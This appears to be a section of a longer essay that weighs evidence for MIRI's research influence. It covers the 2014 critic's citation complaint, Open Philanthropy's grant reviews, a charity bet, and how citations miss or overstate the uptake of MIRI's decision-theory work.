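The critic was su3su2u1, a Tumblr user who had a physics PhD and worked in machine learning. The critic complained that effective altruists were donating to an institute that mainly produced fan fiction and blog posts. The defender was Scott Alexander, a blogger who was then doing psychiatric research. In *Tumblr on MIRI*, his Slate Star Codex post about the exchange, he discloses that he had done odd jobs for MIRI once or twice.

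Alexander began with MIRI's public success, noting that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had taken up the risks of advanced AI and that Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* drew partly on MIRI's ideas. Alexander added that MIRI had run seven research workshops and that people it had influenced now worked at Google. One of them, Shane Legg, had received a MIRI grant for his early work and had helped persuade Google to set up an AI ethics board.

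The critic replied that fame helps with raising money, but a research institute should be judged by whether researchers use its work. MIRI had only ever produced 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations, which many physics students match on their own before finishing a PhD. None of the papers was highly cited. According to the critic, most of the citations came from MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute citing each other, which the critic called an "echo chamber". The critic also claimed to have written one physics paper with more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed journal papers combined.

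Alexander and two others, one of them a MIRI employee, offered several explanations. The field was new, so few people outside it had reason to cite its papers, and no journal existed for work on what happens when machines surpass people. Alexander found four or five names recurring in MIRI's citations, not two, and thought this was normal for a small specialty. The three or four teams studying the psychiatric questionnaire he was researching also mostly cited one another.

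The MIRI employee said that the institute was short-staffed and had nobody whose job was to turn results into publishable papers. It had also decided only in April 2013 to do less outreach and concentrate on mathematics. Other defenders invoked Goodhart's law, arguing that scientists who need publications to keep their jobs spend much of their time formatting and resubmitting papers, and that MIRI's donors had freed it from that.

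The critic did not accept that the institute had only recently become a research organisation, because the critic had heard its speakers describe it as one well before 2013. The critic also said that citations simply "tell you which researchers are paying attention to you", so the argument was not about prestige. In the critic's view, an important paper need not have a huge number of citations, but a paper with only one or two cannot be important, because importance means that people are using the ideas.

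This last step assumes that people who use an idea nearly always cite it, and that people who cite an idea are usually using it. Neither side produced evidence on either assumption.

### Which answers can be checked?

If MIRI had recently turned to mathematics, as claimed, papers should soon have followed, and they did. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's director, counted ten papers on its technical research agendas from January 2015 to March 2016, or about eight a year. The six papers the critic counted over the 14 years since the institute's founding average fewer than one every two years. Some of the ten had not been peer reviewed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but that difference can't explain all of such a large increase.

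Outside attention came more slowly. One commenter on Alexander's post hoped that within a year arXiv would have papers that interested mathematicians with no link to MIRI. Everitt, Leike and Hutter cited five works from the corpus in 2015, but they had started their paper at a MIRI workshop. Among the twelve citing papers sampled, the first by an author with no known tie is Topper's, from 2020.

Gregory Lewis, who criticised MIRI on the EA Forum, made a rough check of whether staff numbers explain its output. He compared MIRI with Norwegian computer scientists, who publish about 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year, and judged its peer-reviewed technical work about on par. By the same standard, the six papers in 14 years that the critic counted are the expected output of less than one full-time researcher, or of one to three if conference presentations are included. The early record is therefore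 unsurprising if MIRI really had so few people doing publishable research, although the critic could answer that a research institute should have had more.

If the circle of citations is narrow because the field is new, outsiders should join in as the field grows, and they seem to have done so in the twelve papers. The defence based on Goodhart's law is much harder to test this way, because anyone who invokes it denies that publications and citations measure quality at all, so somebody has to read the work to test it.

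### The funder's reviewers

Open Philanthropy, a funder that had been talking to MIRI for years, organised such a reading in 2016. It asked for MIRI's best recent results, received five, and gave them to four technical advisers and eight outside academics. Most of the results each went to two advisers and two academics. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

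The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper on software that checks proofs about itself, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy summarized the combined output as about what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" over one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

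None of the five results was about decision theory. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the subject of *Logical Induction*, and the fifth concerned self-reference. The selection also favoured newer staff and avoided older work, partly because Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, had collaborated with MIRI. This ruled out the FairBot paper, which Christiano co-wrote. Soares said afterwards that he might have sent Critch's paper on Löb's theorem if he had been choosing papers to impress outsiders.

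MIRI (2016) reported that the reviews mostly matched Soares's advance predictions, which he had held with low confidence. He had given an 8% chance that outside reviewers would consider one of the papers good and a 20% chance for another. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), he agreed that neither was compelling by itself. One described how to assign probabilities that respect logic, so that two statements known to be incompatible never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other described how to learn from patterns, so that a distant digit of π is judged as likely to be a 5 as a 3. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest versions of the two methods conflicted, and resolving the conflict led to *Logical Induction*. Neither paper would earn a citation for the discovery of this conflict, because it concerns how the two methods relate.

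Soares also gave a reason to expect few citations. MIRI deliberately looks for problems that don't suit the established methods of computer science, because it hopes that some important ones are easy and have been overlooked. His examples include using Löb's theorem in game theory and drawing causal graphs for links that are not causal. Someone who donated to MIRI that year called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair" because the hard part of such work may be stating the problem clearly, after which the proof can be easy.

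Lewis was unpersuaded. MIRI had predicted that reviewers without much more time to talk would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that is right, neither the reviews nor low citation counts are evidence of whether MIRI has made progress. Lewis thought this made MIRI sound like a mystical tradition. If neither readers' opinions nor citations can count against a research group, it is asking donors to trust its judgement.

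### Dewey's exception for decision theory

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which includes decision theory and logical uncertainty. He estimated about a 10% chance that the research, if it matured, would significantly help people build safe advanced AI.

One of his reasons was that few AI researchers advocated the work. He thought MIRI's awkward relations with academia could not fully explain this, because researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, including corrigibility.

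Dewey was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, although few professional philosophers advocated it. He attributed their silence to social dynamics and poor communication. He counted a lack of supporters against MIRI's work in AI but not in philosophy, because he had independent grounds for thinking the philosophical work good.

Those grounds were weak, consisting mainly of conversations with a very small number of philosophers, the absence of good objections and, to a lesser degree, his own reading. MacAskill's critique appeared two years later, so the absence of good objections is now a weaker reason. But Dewey's reasoning also applies to citations. How much a low count should lower someone's opinion of a theory depends on what they have already learned by reading it.

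### The $1,000 wager

Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would judge its research more favourably, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis had called the 2016 review fairly damning. He also thought that MIRI had heavily promoted timeless and updateless decision theory, and that the theories had then become obscure.

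Lewis later announced that he had lost, and Shulman gave the money to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's change of view, which presumably settled the bet, came in 2017, when it recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the annual rate of the 2016 grant. A major reason was a very positive review of *Logical Induction* by a machine learning researcher whom at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated as outstanding. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described this as a favourable update about MIRI's technical output.

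The terms of the bet did not mention logical induction, citations or publications. To win, Shulman needed only a more favourable review, and one enthusiastic reader was apparently enough to produce it. On the balance of its advisers' opinions, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, though it was more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. When it made a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, Open Philanthropy commented that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

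Lewis had asked for a different kind of evidence, such as good papers, esteem from others in the field and contact with industry. He had also said that his doubts would probably go away if logical induction took off. It had 39 recorded citations by April 2026, so Shulman would have found a bet that it would take off much harder to win. The funder's decision shows that one well-placed reader can matter more to an institute's future than dozens of citations, but it doesn't show that other researchers used the result.

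### How influence goes uncited

Credit for an idea can go to a later paper, as it did with DupocBot. Similarly, anyone who uses logical induction will cite Garrabrant and colleagues and probably leave out the two earlier papers whose conflict led to it. A full-text search for distinctive terms such as "FairBot", "updateless" or "XOR blackmail" in papers that cite nothing from the corpus would find likely cases of uncited influence. Common phrases would not work, since other people could have coined them independently.

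People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with inspiring, assisting or incubating several researchers who later did useful work elsewhere. The 2014 critic claimed that people who had worked with MIRI didn't seem to cite it afterwards, which can be checked in their later papers. The known cases are mixed. Critch extended his own theorem at Berkeley with Dennis and Russell, but Bell and colleagues, two of whom had ties to the circle, cited nothing from the corpus.

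A change in someone's research after joining MIRI would not prove that MIRI caused it. Slate Star Codex concedes that Legg and other supporters might have pressed Google for an ethics board even if they had never heard of MIRI. A fairer test would compare the subjects that MIRI workshop attendees and rejected applicants were working on five years later.

Some of MIRI's ideas seem to have spread only by word of mouth. One person who attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory promised to write up an idea from it. He could explain the idea at a party but got lost whenever he tried to write it down, and he described much of what MIRI knows as folklore. The donor who objected to the comparison with a graduate student had once thought decision theory irrelevant to AI safety. MIRI's researchers at first failed to explain the connection to him, and he changed his mind after they succeeded more than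 a year later.

Influence through conversation can be traced in acknowledgements, attendance lists and dated notes. For example, MIRI said that its approach had attracted a lot of interest among professional decision theorists at a conference in Cambridge. The conference programme should name the speakers, and the bibliographies of their later papers would show whether the interest lasted.

But conversation may have spread MIRI's ideas less than its supporters suppose. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and spent some 100 hours on its agenda, much of it talking with staff. When he wrote down what he had understood, Soares found many misunderstandings, for which he blamed himself. If a sympathetic reader misunderstood so much after that much effort, a chat at a workshop probably conveyed little that was precise enough to build on.

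From about 2018, MIRI no longer published its research by default because it feared that publication would speed up the development of superintelligence. Outsiders could neither cite nor use work they could not read, so the policy hides little influence except what staff passed on privately. The seven main works of the corpus were public by then, and some later work, such as the posts on infra-Bayesianism, still appeared on the forums. Evidence of private influence would be a dated document that MIRI releases later, or a paper in which a former employee develops an idea from that period.

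The policy probably reduced citations to the older work, because MIRI's own researchers were among the people most likely to cite it and were now publishing less. This would also raise the share of citations that come from outsiders, which is another reason to be cautious about the rise in that share in the twelve papers.

A MIRI employee who discussed the institute's record with donors around the start of 2026 thought that people overrated the role of secrecy. He said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been worth trying but produced essentially nothing. If so, there may be little hidden work from those years to find. He considered the earlier work on agent foundations a clear success, with many of its ideas now basic to discussions of agency in AI. A search for vocabulary borrowed from that work could test this claim.

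Uncited influence can also be harmful. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's communication style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem of aligning AI with human values, or reluctant to work on it for fear of association with MIRI. Only surveys or interviews could identify researchers who avoid a subject for that reason, because avoiding it produces no citations.

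### How citations overstate influence

Many citations take almost no effort. A researcher can add a work to a list of related papers after reading its abstract, or copy the reference from someone else's list. Kundu and colleagues mention FDT in a footnote, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner discuss Barasz and colleagues in a single sentence. Each of these mentions adds as much to a citation count as a paper that spends ten pages on a proof.

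A simple test is to imagine the citation gone, along with whatever the cited work supplied, and ask whether the paper would lose a theorem, an experiment or its main argument. A hand count of the twelve citing papers gives this result:

| Would the paper lose something essential? | Papers |
|---|---|
| Yes | Topper; Critch and colleagues (2022); Oesterheld's 2022 note; MacDermott and colleagues; Aryal and colleagues; Duclaux and colleagues |
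| No, or probably not | Everitt and colleagues; Kundu and colleagues; Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner; *Policy-Conditioned Policies*; *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* |
| Unclear | Oesterheld's 2019 article |

Six of the twelve papers depend on the corpus. Three of those six are by authors with no known tie to MIRI or the forums. Of these three, only Topper's depends on the FDT family, while the other two rely on infra-Bayesianism and on programs that search for proofs. The classification involves some judgement. Everitt and colleagues, for example, took the toxoplasmosis problem from a MIRI report but could have used the smoking lesion instead.

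Authors also cite out of courtesy, to acknowledge a host, a colleague or a likely referee. Everitt and colleagues mention timeless and updateless decision theory at the end of their 2015 paper, which could be politeness to the workshop's sponsor or a careful survey of related work, but the text alone doesn't show which. Later behaviour is a better guide. Everitt went on to co-write the paper by MacDermott and colleagues, which centres on FDT, so courtesy alone probably doesn't explain his interest.

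Other authors cite a theory in order to argue against it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the leading defenders of causal decision theory this way, and Ahmed's remarks on FDT's counterfactuals treat FDT the same way. A theory cited like this has influenced what people write about, since people don't usually bother to refute a theory they consider too obscure to matter, but it has not necessarily influenced what they believe or build. The critic of 2014 would have to count such citations as attention, but they count for much less by that critic's final standard, which is whether people are using the ideas.

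Citation totals also don't reflect where a citation appears. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook cites a paper by Yudkowsky in its discussion of whether AI could end the human race, as Slate Star Codex points out. Thousands of students may have learned of MIRI's concerns there, yet the reference adds one to the count, the same as a footnote in an unread preprint. This citation is about the dangers of AI, so it isn't evidence of the decision theory's reach.

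### Three claims and the citations they predict

If the corpus had no reach beyond the people who produced it, nearly all its citations should come from its authors and their associates, and strangers should cite it only in passing or as a foil. Citations should also have dwindled after 2018, when MIRI's own researchers began to publish less. Searches for its vocabulary in other work should find little, and former staff should drop the subject when they move to other employers. The strict claim that the corpus had no outside reach is easy to refute, because a single paper by a stranger that depends on the corpus is enough.

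A more moderate claim is that the work had some reach, mostly through a few people. If so, a small number of authors should account for most of the substantial citations, outsiders should mainly learn of the work from them, and two or three results should attract most of the interest. One way to check is to remove the papers by the best-connected authors, Critch, Oesterheld and Everitt. That leaves three of the six dependent papers, one of which, by Duclaux and colleagues, answers a question that Critch's group had posed.

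If the corpus had a founding influence on a field, the field's earliest papers should cite it for their central ideas, and surveys should name it as an origin. Its direct citations might later fall as newer researchers cite its successors instead, so a low citation total today is compatible with both a founding influence and no influence. Checking whether the early papers and the successors cite the corpus can distinguish the two cases.

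Almost everything in a field is connected if references are followed back far enough. If each paper has 30 references, two steps back from any paper lead to as many as 900 works and three steps to as many as 27,000, so a link at three steps means very little. A useful study would stop at two steps and compare how often references lead to the MIRI and LessWrong work with how often they lead to another possible founding work, such as Tennenholtz's 2004 paper.

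That comparison would probably go badly for MIRI in the study of program equilibrium as a whole, since Tennenholtz defined the concept before any of the corpus existed. A claim limited to cooperation through proofs is more likely to hold up. For research on cooperation among AI systems more generally, the obvious starting points are the two agendas of 2020, Clifton's and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. If the corpus had a founding influence there, both agendas should cite it for something essential to them.
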